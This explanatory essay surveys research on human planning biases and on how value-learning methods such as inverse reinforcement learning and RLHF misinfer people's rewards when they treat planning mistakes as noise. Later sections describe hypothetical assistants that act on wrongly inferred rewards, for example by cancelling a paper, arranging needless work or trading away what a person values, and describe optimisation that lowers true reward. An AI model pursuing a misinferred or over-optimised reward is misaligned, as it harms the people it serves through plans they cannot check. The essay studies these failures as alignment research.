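People also underestimate how long their plans will take, even when they know that similar plans have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would hand in their nearly finished honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When the researchers asked for a date that assumed everything would go "as poorly as it possibly could", fewer than half finished even by then.

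In a second study, students named tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For academic tasks, they predicted 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% sure of finishing on time, but only 37% did. Telling half of them that the study would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that the students were just trying to look efficient.

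In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience. They were following a single course of events in which the plan works. Suppose a thesis has five stages that take six days each, and each stage has a 0.3 chance of a setback that adds ten days. Without setbacks the thesis takes 30 days, but the probability of that is only 0.7⁵, or 0.17, and the average time is 45 days.

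The size of the error varied. In the third study, students stated their deadline before making a prediction. They predicted 6.0 days and took 7.1. In all three studies, students who predicted longer times also tended to take longer. The bias disappeared in a fourth study when students had to connect their past experience to the new task. In a fifth, people overestimated how long someone else would take. A person may therefore be too optimistic about their own plan but too pessimistic if a colleague were to carry it out.

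### Thinking through each case

Evaluating a branching plan requires contingent reasoning, which means working out what would follow in each possible case without knowing which will occur. One basic rule for this is the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Under this principle, someone who would prefer x to y after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, should prefer x to y before finding out.

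Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir described people breaking this rule in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). In one problem, students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday. More than half would buy it if they had passed, and more than half would also buy it if they had failed. But if they did not yet know the result, only about a third would buy it, and most would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they found out. Tversky and Shafir argued that people have a different reason to buy in each case, perhaps to celebrate or to recover, but no clear reason until they know the result. When people were already aware of what they would choose after each result, they followed the rule.

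The effect has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, a 2021 study of 890 people by Ziano and colleagues. They confirmed that people pay to find out the result before deciding, and the association was somewhat stronger than in the original study (0.30 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). They did not confirm a second finding, that people decline to repeat a gamble when they don't know the result of the first one, even though they would repeat it after either a win or a loss. The evidence is therefore better for unnecessary waiting than for turning down a good gamble.

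Larger failures appear in experiments with real payoffs. In a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014), computers cast the other votes. A person's vote mattered only when those votes were split, and a split revealed which vote was right. The person could therefore work out how to vote by assuming that their vote mattered. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) report in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* that about 76% of people consistently voted correctly when they saw the other votes first. When they then had to vote without seeing them, only about 22% did. Most people could vote correctly when shown the relevant case, but did not identify that case on their own.

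Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, later found the same difficulty behind many well-known anomalies, including overbidding in auctions. People often chose differently when the experimenters drew their attention to the cases where their choice would affect the result.

### Is the difficulty uncertainty, or the number of cases?

A plan with several branches has more cases to consider than a plan with one, and it also leaves the person unsure which case will occur. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues separated these two difficulties with a game about buying firms. The player named a price. If the price was at least as high as a firm's value, the player bought the firm at that price and received one and a half times its value. With one firm worth 20 and another worth 120, the two sensible offers lead to these profits:

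| Offer | Profit on the firm worth 20 | Profit on the firm worth 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 0 (no sale) | 10 |
| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −30 |

One group of players made a single offer that went to both firms, so a player who offered 20 earned exactly 10. Another group made an offer to just one firm, which was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120. The researchers doubled the second group's payoffs so that each offer earned the same on average in both groups. Both groups had to work out the same four profits, but only the second faced any uncertainty.

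To count as successful, a player had to choose the lower value in the last five of 20 rounds like this one, and then the higher value in five further rounds where the two values were close together and the higher offer was better. Other players had an easier task, with one firm whose value they knew. The success rates were:

| Version | Players who succeeded |
|---|---|
| One firm of known value | 62.6% |
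| Two firms of known value | 41.5% |
| One firm with two possible values | 19.7% |

Adding a second case lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, and adding uncertainty lowered it by another 22. People who enjoy risk might have had good reason to offer 120 in the first set of rounds for the chance to make a profit of 60. The researchers therefore also analyzed the last five rounds separately, because the higher offer there was better for anyone who prefers more money to less. In those rounds, 65% succeeded with two known firms and 48% with one uncertain firm.

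In written advice to a future participant, 52.5% of the players who had faced two known firms mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 26.6% of those who had faced one uncertain firm. This difference accounted for more than half of the gap in performance. Uncertainty seems to keep many people from listing the cases, a step that comes before any arithmetic.

More than a third of the players failed even with one firm and no uncertainty (the first row of the table), where the best offer was the firm's value. So some of the failures in the harder versions must have come from inattention or misunderstanding, not from difficulty with branches.

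### Predicting later choices

The value of a branch depends on what someone will do when they reach it. Suppose option A leads to a later choice between 10 and 0, and option B to a later choice between 8 and 7. A person who looks ahead compares 10 with 8 and takes A, but someone who mistakenly treats the later choice as a coin flip compares the averages, 5 and 7.5, and takes B.

In *Do People Plan?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2009) tested whether people plan ahead in two-stage decisions. They designed the decisions so that a person's attitude to risk could not explain a wrong first choice. More than half of the participants did not appear to plan ahead, whether they or another player made the second choice, and practice helped little.

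Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, studied the same problem in a bargaining game. Two players had up to three rounds to divide a sum of money. If a player rejected an offer, the sum shrank, from $5 in the first round to $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. A player who cares only about money and reasons backward knows that whoever makes the last offer can keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, the other player must therefore offer about $1.25, which leaves about $1.25 to keep. So in the first round, an offer of about $1.25 is enough.

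People offered $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to a computer that they knew would play by backward induction, and $1.22 to it after the researchers taught them backward induction. By this measure, a concern for fairness explains about 27 cents of the original offer and a failure to reason backward explains about 62 cents. An observer who saw only the original offers might conclude that people cared more about fairness than they did. Players had to choose to reveal the amounts for each round, and untrained players did not look at them in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires.

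### Risk or complexity?

Someone may value a plan at more or less than its average outcome because they have a real taste for or against risk. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known description of how people depart from expected utility. It includes a "fourfold pattern" in which people value small chances of a gain and large chances of a loss as though they liked risk, and large chances of a gain and small chances of a loss as though they disliked it. It also includes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

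Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns appear even without risk. People saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the "lottery" version, they received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Valuing this mirror at anything but $22.50 is a mistake, whatever a person thinks about risk.

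The 184 people in the main experiment made such mistakes in the pattern that prospect theory describes. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If a taste for or against risk caused the patterns, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Using simpler numbers barely changed the results. When the experiment was run with students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker but still present in both versions.

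Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity, meaning the effort of combining many parts into one value. If this is right, it matters a great deal for long plans, which have far more parts than the lotteries in the study.

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn disputed the result on the blog Data Colada, drawing on a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Some participants had probably mistaken the mirrors for lotteries.

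Simonsohn also argued that careless answers can create the fourfold pattern by themselves, because random answers on a limited scale average near its middle. Suppose three quarters of people correctly value 10% of $25 at $2.50, while the others pick numbers at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, which raises the overall mean to $5, double the correct value. For 90% of $25, the same mixture gives a mean of $20 instead of $22.50. The median stays correct in both cases. A further paper, announced as *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, similarly attributes most of the mirror results to people who choose at random.

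In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along. Even among people who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors departed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was similarly strong. About 75% of all errors ran in that same direction. Oprea also denied claiming that people treat mirrors and lotteries identically.

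The reply shows that the result does not depend only on people who failed the questions, but it does not fully answer the point about carelessness. In the example above, random answers would also produce a majority of errors in the "right" direction, because nine out of ten would be higher than $2.50. Careless people would also tend to be careless in both versions, which would create a correlation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people misjudge the value of something they have to add up from many parts, but not good evidence of how much of their behaviour towards real risks comes from such misjudgment.

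Oprea's result is also in some tension with the game about buying firms. Removing uncertainty doubled the success rate in that game, but Oprea saw little change when he removed it. This may be because two firms for sale are easier to picture than a payment averaged over 100 boxes. If Oprea's critics are right, the two studies agree better, since the people who understood the mirrors did better without risk.

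Other researchers have questioned whether mistakes in riskless choices can be used to infer mistakes in risky ones. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared this inference with two other ways of spotting mistakes in risky choices, asking people how confident they were and looking for specific misunderstandings. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes. A response, *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, defends conclusions supported by several independent kinds of evidence.

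### How the errors combine in one plan

Errors in combining probabilities do not cancel out over many choices, because their direction depends on the structure of the plan. Compare two ways of reaching the same goal. The first needs five steps to succeed, each with probability 0.9. The second allows up to three attempts, each with probability 0.3, and any one success is enough. Suppose that a person's estimate always ends up halfway between the probability of a single step and the right answer:

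| Plan | Single step | True chance of success | Person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps that must all succeed | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Three attempts, one success needed | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The second plan is better, but this person will choose the first every time. A learner that assumes the person knows the correct probabilities will have to explain the choice in some other way, perhaps by inferring that they dislike repeated attempts.

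Several of the other errors favour the same kind of plan. People who imagine only that everything will go smoothly will underestimate the delays in long plans they intend to carry out themselves. People who don't foresee that they will pick the best option later will undervalue plans that keep options open, as in the choice between A and B above. The error in the game about firms is related, because offering 120 looks attractive to someone who thinks mainly about the case where the firm is worth 120.

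The disjunction effect works against this tendency, because people who pay to delay a decision pay too much to keep an option open. A learner could infer from the payment that the exam result affects whether they want the holiday, although they would buy it either way. Careless answers on a limited scale push low values up and high values down, so people seem to care less about the difference between a poor plan and a good one than they do.

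## What does a value learner infer if it treats planning mistakes as random noise?

Suppose a person chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Option B gives nothing for the first two steps and a reward of R on the third. R is 10 for this person, but they look only two steps ahead. Within those two steps, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so they choose A.

A learner watches this choice without knowing R. It starts out thinking that R is equally likely to be 0 or 10. It also assumes that the person sees both options to the end and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. That value is a common default. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often left β out of the formula altogether, which amounts to setting it to 1. The learner then calculates how likely the choice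 of A was in each case:

If R = 0: P(A) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731

If R = 10: P(A) = e¹ / (e¹ + e¹⁰) = 2.718 / 22,029 = 0.000123

The first number is about 5,900 times the second. The learner began with even odds, so its odds that R is 0 are now about 5,900 to 1. After a single choice, the probability it assigns to the true value of R has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00017.

The odds are so extreme because the formula makes mistakes that lose many points very rare. With β = 1, someone who saw the whole of option B would take A, giving up 9 points, only about once in 8,100 choices. If the learner were comparing 0 with 5 instead of 0 with 10, the same choice would give odds of only 41 to 1. So the more valuable the thing the person overlooked, the surer the learner becomes that it is worthless.

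The formula also puts the error at the wrong step. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every action exactly, with randomness entering only when they act on those values. The person in the example chose reliably but used a wrong value for B.

### Why more data makes the inference worse

If mistakes were random, more data would help. For example, if someone sees that B is worth 10 but takes A once by accident, each later choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of R = 10 by 3.7, so seven such choices are enough to outweigh the slip.

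The person who looks only two steps ahead keeps taking A. After two choices, the learner's odds that R is 0 are 35 million to 1. If the person is a little erratic and takes B 27% of the time, as the formula predicts for someone who values A at 1 and B at 0, the odds in favour of R = 0 still grow by a factor of about 400 per choice on average.

A learner that considers more possible values of R can make a larger error. If the person chooses A every time, the best-fitting explanation is that they dislike the outcome at the end of B. After 20 choices of A, R = −10 is about 500 times as likely as R = 0. To the learner, a person who never thought about the third step appears to be avoiding it.

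Evans and colleagues point out that when a bias repeatedly keeps people from choosing an option, a learner may conclude that they do not want it. In one of their examples, an imaginary person goes to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, the person takes a detour that avoids passing another donut shop. A model with only random noise infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café trip as an accident. A model that allows for temptation assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. These judgments were almost evenly split and cannot be checked against a true answer, because the person is invented, but many of the participants evidently did not just count visits.

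Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage in simulations. They simulated people with several biases, including short planning horizons, over-optimism and an illusion of control, and had a learner infer from their behaviour what they wanted. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function, so a lower score is better.

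In the two-option example, suppose R is 0 for half of all people and 10 for the other half, and everyone takes A because nobody looks three steps ahead. A learner that ignores their choices and stays at 50:50 has a log loss of 0.69. A learner that applies the noise model to one choice has almost no loss when R is 0 and a loss of 8.7 when R is 10. Its average loss is 4.3, so it does worse than the learner that ignores the choices.

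In simulations by Chan and colleagues, too, treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference at all. The harm was much larger than the differences between biases when the learner knew which one the person had. In one of their illustrations, which closely resembles the example above, a simulated person in a grid walks to a nearby reward because the other reward lies beyond their planning range. The learner concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the other or more.

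All these people were simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what the learner inferred. In the randomly generated problems, the learner also assumed β = 10, which makes it very confident in whatever it infers. A learner that expected more mistakes would have lost less.

### Does it help to assume more noise?

Lowering β makes the learner expect more mistakes, which slows its inference but doesn't change the conclusion it eventually reaches. With β = 0.1, one choice of A moves the odds in the example to only 1.8 to 1, but ten choices move them to about 390 to 1.

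It is still safer to set β too low than too high. Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a person chooses badly, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the odds after one choice from 5,900:1 to about 58 million:1. But if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices at any β.

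A better approach might be to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues first showed the learner simulated people pursuing goals it already knew. The learner found the β that best fitted this behaviour, then used it to infer an unknown goal. For short-sighted people, this worked better than assuming β = 1. For over-optimistic people, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, it made no difference. In many cases, a learner that knew the actual bias still did much better than one that used the fitted β.

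The two-option example suggests why the results vary. If the learner measures β on choices where a known reward of 10 lies three steps away, it finds that the person passes up the reward most of the time. Its best option is then to set β to 0, treating the person's choices as uninformative. This avoids a false conclusion about R but teaches the learner nothing about it. If the learner instead measures β on choices where everything happens within two steps, the person looks reliable. The learner then assumes the person is equally reliable on the three-step choice and makes the original error. A single value of β cannot represent someone who plans reliably up to two steps ahead but doesn't see what lies beyond that.

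Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method with seven real people, and using a measured β improved what the learner could infer from their demonstrations. The demonstrations were hard because the researchers had made the controls slippery, which causes errors much closer to random noise than planning errors are. This small study therefore gives little evidence that the method works for long plans.

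### Predicting people well with the wrong values

In the two-option example, the learner's predictions would not reveal that its beliefs are badly wrong. A person who cares about R but looks only two steps ahead makes the same choices between A and B as a person who looks all the way ahead and doesn't care about R. The wrong reward function therefore predicts every choice between A and B as well as the true explanation does.

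Procrastination has a similar effect over several days. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one day and lowers her utility by 1 because it is tedious. The finished paper is worth 5 to her, minus 0.1 for each day she delays. The learner is given the penalties for tedium and delay but has to infer whether the finished paper is worth 5 or 0 to her. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 5.

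If Alice cared about the paper and planned well, she would write it on the first day, since waiting only lowers the payoff. The formula gives her a 38% chance of waiting on any given day if she cares, and a chance of over 99% if she doesn't. So after six days of waiting the learner puts the odds at about 340 to 1 that she doesn't care, and after eight days at about 2,400 to 1. On the ninth day she writes the paper. Someone who didn't care would do that about once in 8,100 cases, so after nine days of watching her, the learner puts the odds at only 3.4 to 1 that she does care.

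Many people put off things that matter to them. Suppose Alice gives everything after today half as much weight as today and always expects to write the paper tomorrow. She then has a 90% chance of waiting on each of the first eight days and will almost certainly write the paper on the ninth. After six days of waiting, a learner that accounted for this would put the odds against her caring about the paper at less than 2 to 1. The noise-only learner would be nearly certain that she doesn't care, and an assistant relying on it might cancel the paper to make room for something else.

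Long efforts towards a distant goal cause the opposite mistake. If someone does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that infers they enjoy dull work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that identifies the goal could get all 100 right, but only if it also correctly models how the work leads to the goal. If errors in its model of the plan make it mispredict two days, it gets 98 right, fewer than the learner that inferred the wrong values.

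The result is similar when the learners are scored on the probabilities they assign. Suppose the first learner gives a 99% chance of dull work every day. Its one failure lowers its score a lot, but to beat it, the learner that knows the goal must still give an average probability of about 94.6% to what the person does each day. The threshold is higher for a longer project because the one revealing day makes up a smaller share of the record.

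The difference between the two learners matters as soon as circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal becomes available, the first learner will predict that the person will keep doing the dull work, and an assistant that relies on this learner may even arrange more of it. Choosing the model that best predicts past behaviour doesn't prevent this mistake, because that behaviour includes no case where the shortcut was available.

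Real behaviour gives a learner much more to predict than a daily record of "work" or "no work". A student preparing for an exam reads what is on the syllabus and stops when the exam is over, whereas one who enjoyed dull reading would read anything. With enough detail of this kind, a learner that accounts for the exam will probably, in many cases, predict better than one that assumes the student enjoys the reading. To do so, it needs a model that can turn the student's goal into detailed predictions, including predictions of the student's planning mistakes.

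Even very detailed data might not show a learner what people want. In some of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of extremely short-sighted people, the noise model fitted well by the usual checks. It could reproduce their behaviour almost perfectly, and the measured β stayed nearly the same from one goal to another. The learner still could not tell what these people wanted, because every candidate reward function accounted for their behaviour about equally well.

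Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that this gap between predicting what people do and learning what they want is widespread. They imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owners eat to learn their preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. The pantry seems to work better as its predictions improve, even though its owners would rather not have some of what they eat in the house. They make the same point about recommender systems, which are built to predict clicks as a way of identifying preferences, even though people often click without thinking.

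A system can make this mistake without containing a Boltzmann formula. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of language models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people actually made. Those models are now old, but the result shows that training on large amounts of human writing does not by itself guarantee realistic predictions of how people choose.

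### When two systems share the decision

In the examples so far, the person has one set of wants but plans badly. Psychologists also describe decisions as a contest between a fast, automatic "system 1" and a slower, deliberate "system 2". Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tested what a learner infers about a person with both systems if it assumes a single rational planner.

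His simulated person is on a diet and can have a donut or a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0. System 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but resisting system 1 takes effort, and the effort is proportional to how much system 1 would lose:

value of an option = its value to system 2 − ψ · (system 1's loss compared with its favourite)

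The donut is therefore worth −1, and the kale is worth 1 − ψ. When both are within reach, the person takes the kale only if ψ is 2 or less. System 1 also discounts the future much more steeply, which makes the donut easier to resist from a distance. In the simulation, ψ is 5, and value shrinks by 40% per step for system 1 but only 1% for system 2. With these numbers, a person making a single choice in advance would pick the donut if the food is zero or one step away, but the kale if it is two steps away.

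Peysakhovich placed this person on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. The person takes a route to the smoothie that avoids the donut when starting far away, but eats the donut when starting close to it. He then gave a standard IRL method 50 recorded walks from all over the grid, along with the true discount rates. The method inferred that the person likes donuts. It had no other way to account for the walks that started near the donut, because a single rational planner who disliked donuts would never walk up and eat one.

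The data included plenty of evidence for the other reading, since the person went out of their way to avoid the donut. Methods that assumed the right kind of two-system person recovered both sets of values and found that only system 1 liked donuts. But assuming two systems was not always enough. In one version of the person, system 1 foresees that system 2 will resist later, and in the other it doesn't. A learner built for the version without this foresight drew the wrong conclusion about the version with it.

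If an assistant used the standard method to decide whether to offer this person a donut or nothing, it would offer the donut, and system 2 would be worse off. Peysakhovich counts that as harm because he assumes system 2's values are the person's true ones. Someone who thinks the pleasure of a donut also counts would see the offer as a smaller mistake or no mistake at all. On either view, the simulation shows that the standard method misses the conflict.

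### What happens when a system acts on the inference

A wrong belief about R does no harm while the learner only watches. Suppose an assistant now makes choices for the person in the two-option example, using the inferred value R = 0 in place of the true value of 10:

| Choice | What the person would do | What the assistant does | Loss caused by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now, or R after three steps | Take the 1 | Takes the 1 | 0 |
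| 1 now, or R at the next step | Take R | Takes the 1 | 9 |
| Keep R, due at the next step, or give it up for 0.1 | Keep R | Gives it up | 9.9 |

In the familiar choice, the assistant does no worse than the person would have done alone. The losses appear in the new choices, where R is close enough for the person to see it. The third row also shows how a capable assistant can do more damage than a weak one. If the capable assistant finds many ways to trade away something it thinks is worthless for small gains elsewhere, it will use them all. Unlike the person, it plans far ahead, so it can pursue the wrong reward through long plans that the person couldn't have made and can't easily check.

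Most learned reward functions are partly right, and optimising them can then help at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this by splitting the learned reward into what people would really accept, q, and something that merely went along with it in the data, s:

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

RLHF raises the probability of outputs with a high learned reward r, and a parameter λ limits how far the system may move from its original behaviour. Suppose the system starts out producing two plans equally often, a good one that pays off slowly (q = 1, s = 0) and a bad one that pays off quickly (q = 0, s = 1). If raters who look only a few steps ahead have given quick payoffs too much weight, α might be 0.4, which gives the good plan a learned reward of 0.4 and the bad plan 0.6. The share of good plans then falls from 50% to 45% with gentle optimisation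 (λ = 1) and to 12% with strong optimisation (λ = 0.1). In the paper's own example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found a related pattern in simulations across many environments, where optimising an imperfect reward beyond a certain point often lowers the true reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) identify the main cause in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A system that optimises a learned reward moves into situations that were rare in the data, and a small average error on the data doesn't ensure that the reward is accurate there.

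Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, centred a talk on the same concern. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argued that a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous once a system can pursue it coherently in new situations, for example over a longer time horizon than in training. She agreed with the common reply that a system clever enough to do this would probably also know what people really want, but pointed out that developers still train systems towards a reward learned from human feedback, and nobody has a dependable way to replace that reward with the system's own knowledge.

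Dragan also recommended that systems stay uncertain about what people want when the data doesn't settle it. This would help with situations that never came up, but not with feedback that is wrong in a consistent direction. The learner in the two-option example was uncertain as she recommends, starting at 50:50 and updating by the rules of probability, and it still became almost certain of something false.

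### Copying the person instead

A system could also imitate what the person does without inferring values. In the two-option example, an imitator takes A whenever the person would and, like the person, loses 9 points each time compared with the best choice. But it doesn't infer that R is worthless, so it has no reason to trade R away.

An imitator must act even in situations it hasn't seen, and an early mistake can lead it into many more of them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes a cautious design in which the imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the person would take each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge stays below a limit. The requests for help also quickly become rarer. The first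 time such an imitator was offered 0.1 in exchange for R, it would probably ask the person, who can see R at that distance and would refuse.

The guarantee protects only against actions the person would have been unlikely to take. If a short-sighted person regularly chooses plans that end badly, a faithful imitator will choose them too. Such an imitator therefore offers little to someone who wants help with a long plan because they can't judge it well. To do better than the person, a system has to decide which of their choices were mistakes, which again requires a planner model.

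## How accurate must the model of human planning be?

No model of human planning will match people exactly, so a value learner always works with a somewhat inaccurate one. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, better psychology will steadily produce better value learners. But if a small error can ruin the inference, better psychology may not be enough. Theorems support both possibilities, and they are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

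### Building planners with known biases

Chan and colleagues gave their simulated people biases by changing the calculation that backward induction repeats, known as the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the reward r may depend on where the action leads. An optimal planner repeats the update until the values stop changing. Each bias changes one part of it:

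| Part | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average the actions, with more weight on better ones | Random mistakes |
| Probabilities T | Raise each to a power n above 1, then rescale | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities T | Give more weight to good outcomes, then rescale | Over-optimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large amounts and count losses more heavily | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
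| Sum of present and later reward | Use the larger of the two | Attention only to the best moment |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it | Steep discounting |
| Number of updates | Stop after h | Short planning depth |

With n = 2, for example, the baker would treat her 0.8 chance of good weather as 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. The pruning seen in the London game also fits this scheme, since it amounts to multiplying V(s′) by 1 − q after a large loss. Splitting a plan into parts is harder to express as a change to one term.

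### What a correctly modelled mistake can reveal

A short-sighted planner can be easier to learn from than a perfect one. Suppose a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearby one is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner walks to the distant reward in both cases. Someone who can't see that far takes the nearby reward only if it is worth something, so an observer can infer its value from where they walk. Chan and colleagues found that short-sighted planners did this in a small grid.

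They also proved that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action is worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner always takes the first action, so its choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. After seeing enough choices, a learner can infer θ from how often the person takes the first action.

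In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The learner considered four reward functions, which differed only in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and watching them lowered the learner's log loss by only 0.004 from its starting value of 1.386. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them lowered the log loss by 0.696, about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

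Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 randomly generated problems. Every bias except the distorted reward, when set to at least one of the strengths tested, made long records of behaviour more informative than a perfect planner's. This comparison overstates the benefit of bias, because it uses the best strength for each bias, chosen after the results were known, and many other strengths made the inference worse. The learner also knew exactly how each person was biased.

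Accounting for the bias doesn't let a learner infer the value of a reward the person never considers. The person in the last section chooses between 1 now and R on the third step but looks only two steps ahead. A learner that accounts for this predicts that they will choose A equally often whether R is 0 or 10, so seeing their choice leaves its estimate at 50:50 between the two values. It avoids the false conclusion, but to learn R it needs to see a choice in which R is within two steps.

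A learner that assumes noisy rationality loses both the extra information and this protection. Chan and colleagues found that assuming noise made the learner perform much worse in the driving simulation. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general rule connecting the two errors. They measured the error in the planner model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

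D = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / m(a) )

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and m(a) is the probability under the model. D is 0 if the two agree everywhere. If a person takes one of two options 73% of the time and the model gives it 60%, D is about 0.04. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true parameter θ* and the inferred θ̃.

Hong and colleagues' first result is a worst case. When actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observed choices and any D above 0, however small, there could be a person whom the model describes that well but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In their example, people pick a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are best if θ is near 0, and high numbers are best if θ is near 1. One person with θ near 0 behaves as the model predicts, except that they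 greatly overvalue a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is too narrow to affect D much, but if the learner's only observation falls inside it, the learner infers that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's error has to occur at exactly the observed actions.

Their second result is a guarantee:

expected value of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D is averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The guarantee requires that a single reward fits the data best. It also requires each action's log probability, as a function of θ, to curve downward everywhere at a rate of at least c, both for the person and in the model. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become more attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when θ is below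 4 or above 6 but not in between.

The role of c is easiest to see with unlimited data. No reward can make the model fit the choices better than the person's real probabilities do, so the true reward fits at most D worse than the best-fitting one. If the fit worsens quickly on either side of the best-fitting reward, the true reward must be close to it, but if the fit is nearly flat, the true reward could be far away.

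For particular biases, the guarantee also weakens as plans get longer. If Δ is the largest gap between the probabilities a person believes and the real ones, then D is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.98 extends the horizon over which rewards matter from about 10 steps to about 50, and makes this limit 25 times higher. A similar limit applies when the discount factor is wrong.

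Hong and colleagues then tested how the errors grow in practice. In gridworlds, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal of unknown worth. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. As the biases grew, the reward error rose with D, without sudden jumps. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the learner had to infer where the pad was.

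Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then shifted the learner's model in stages from near-optimal play towards this imitation, and the reward error fell as they did so.

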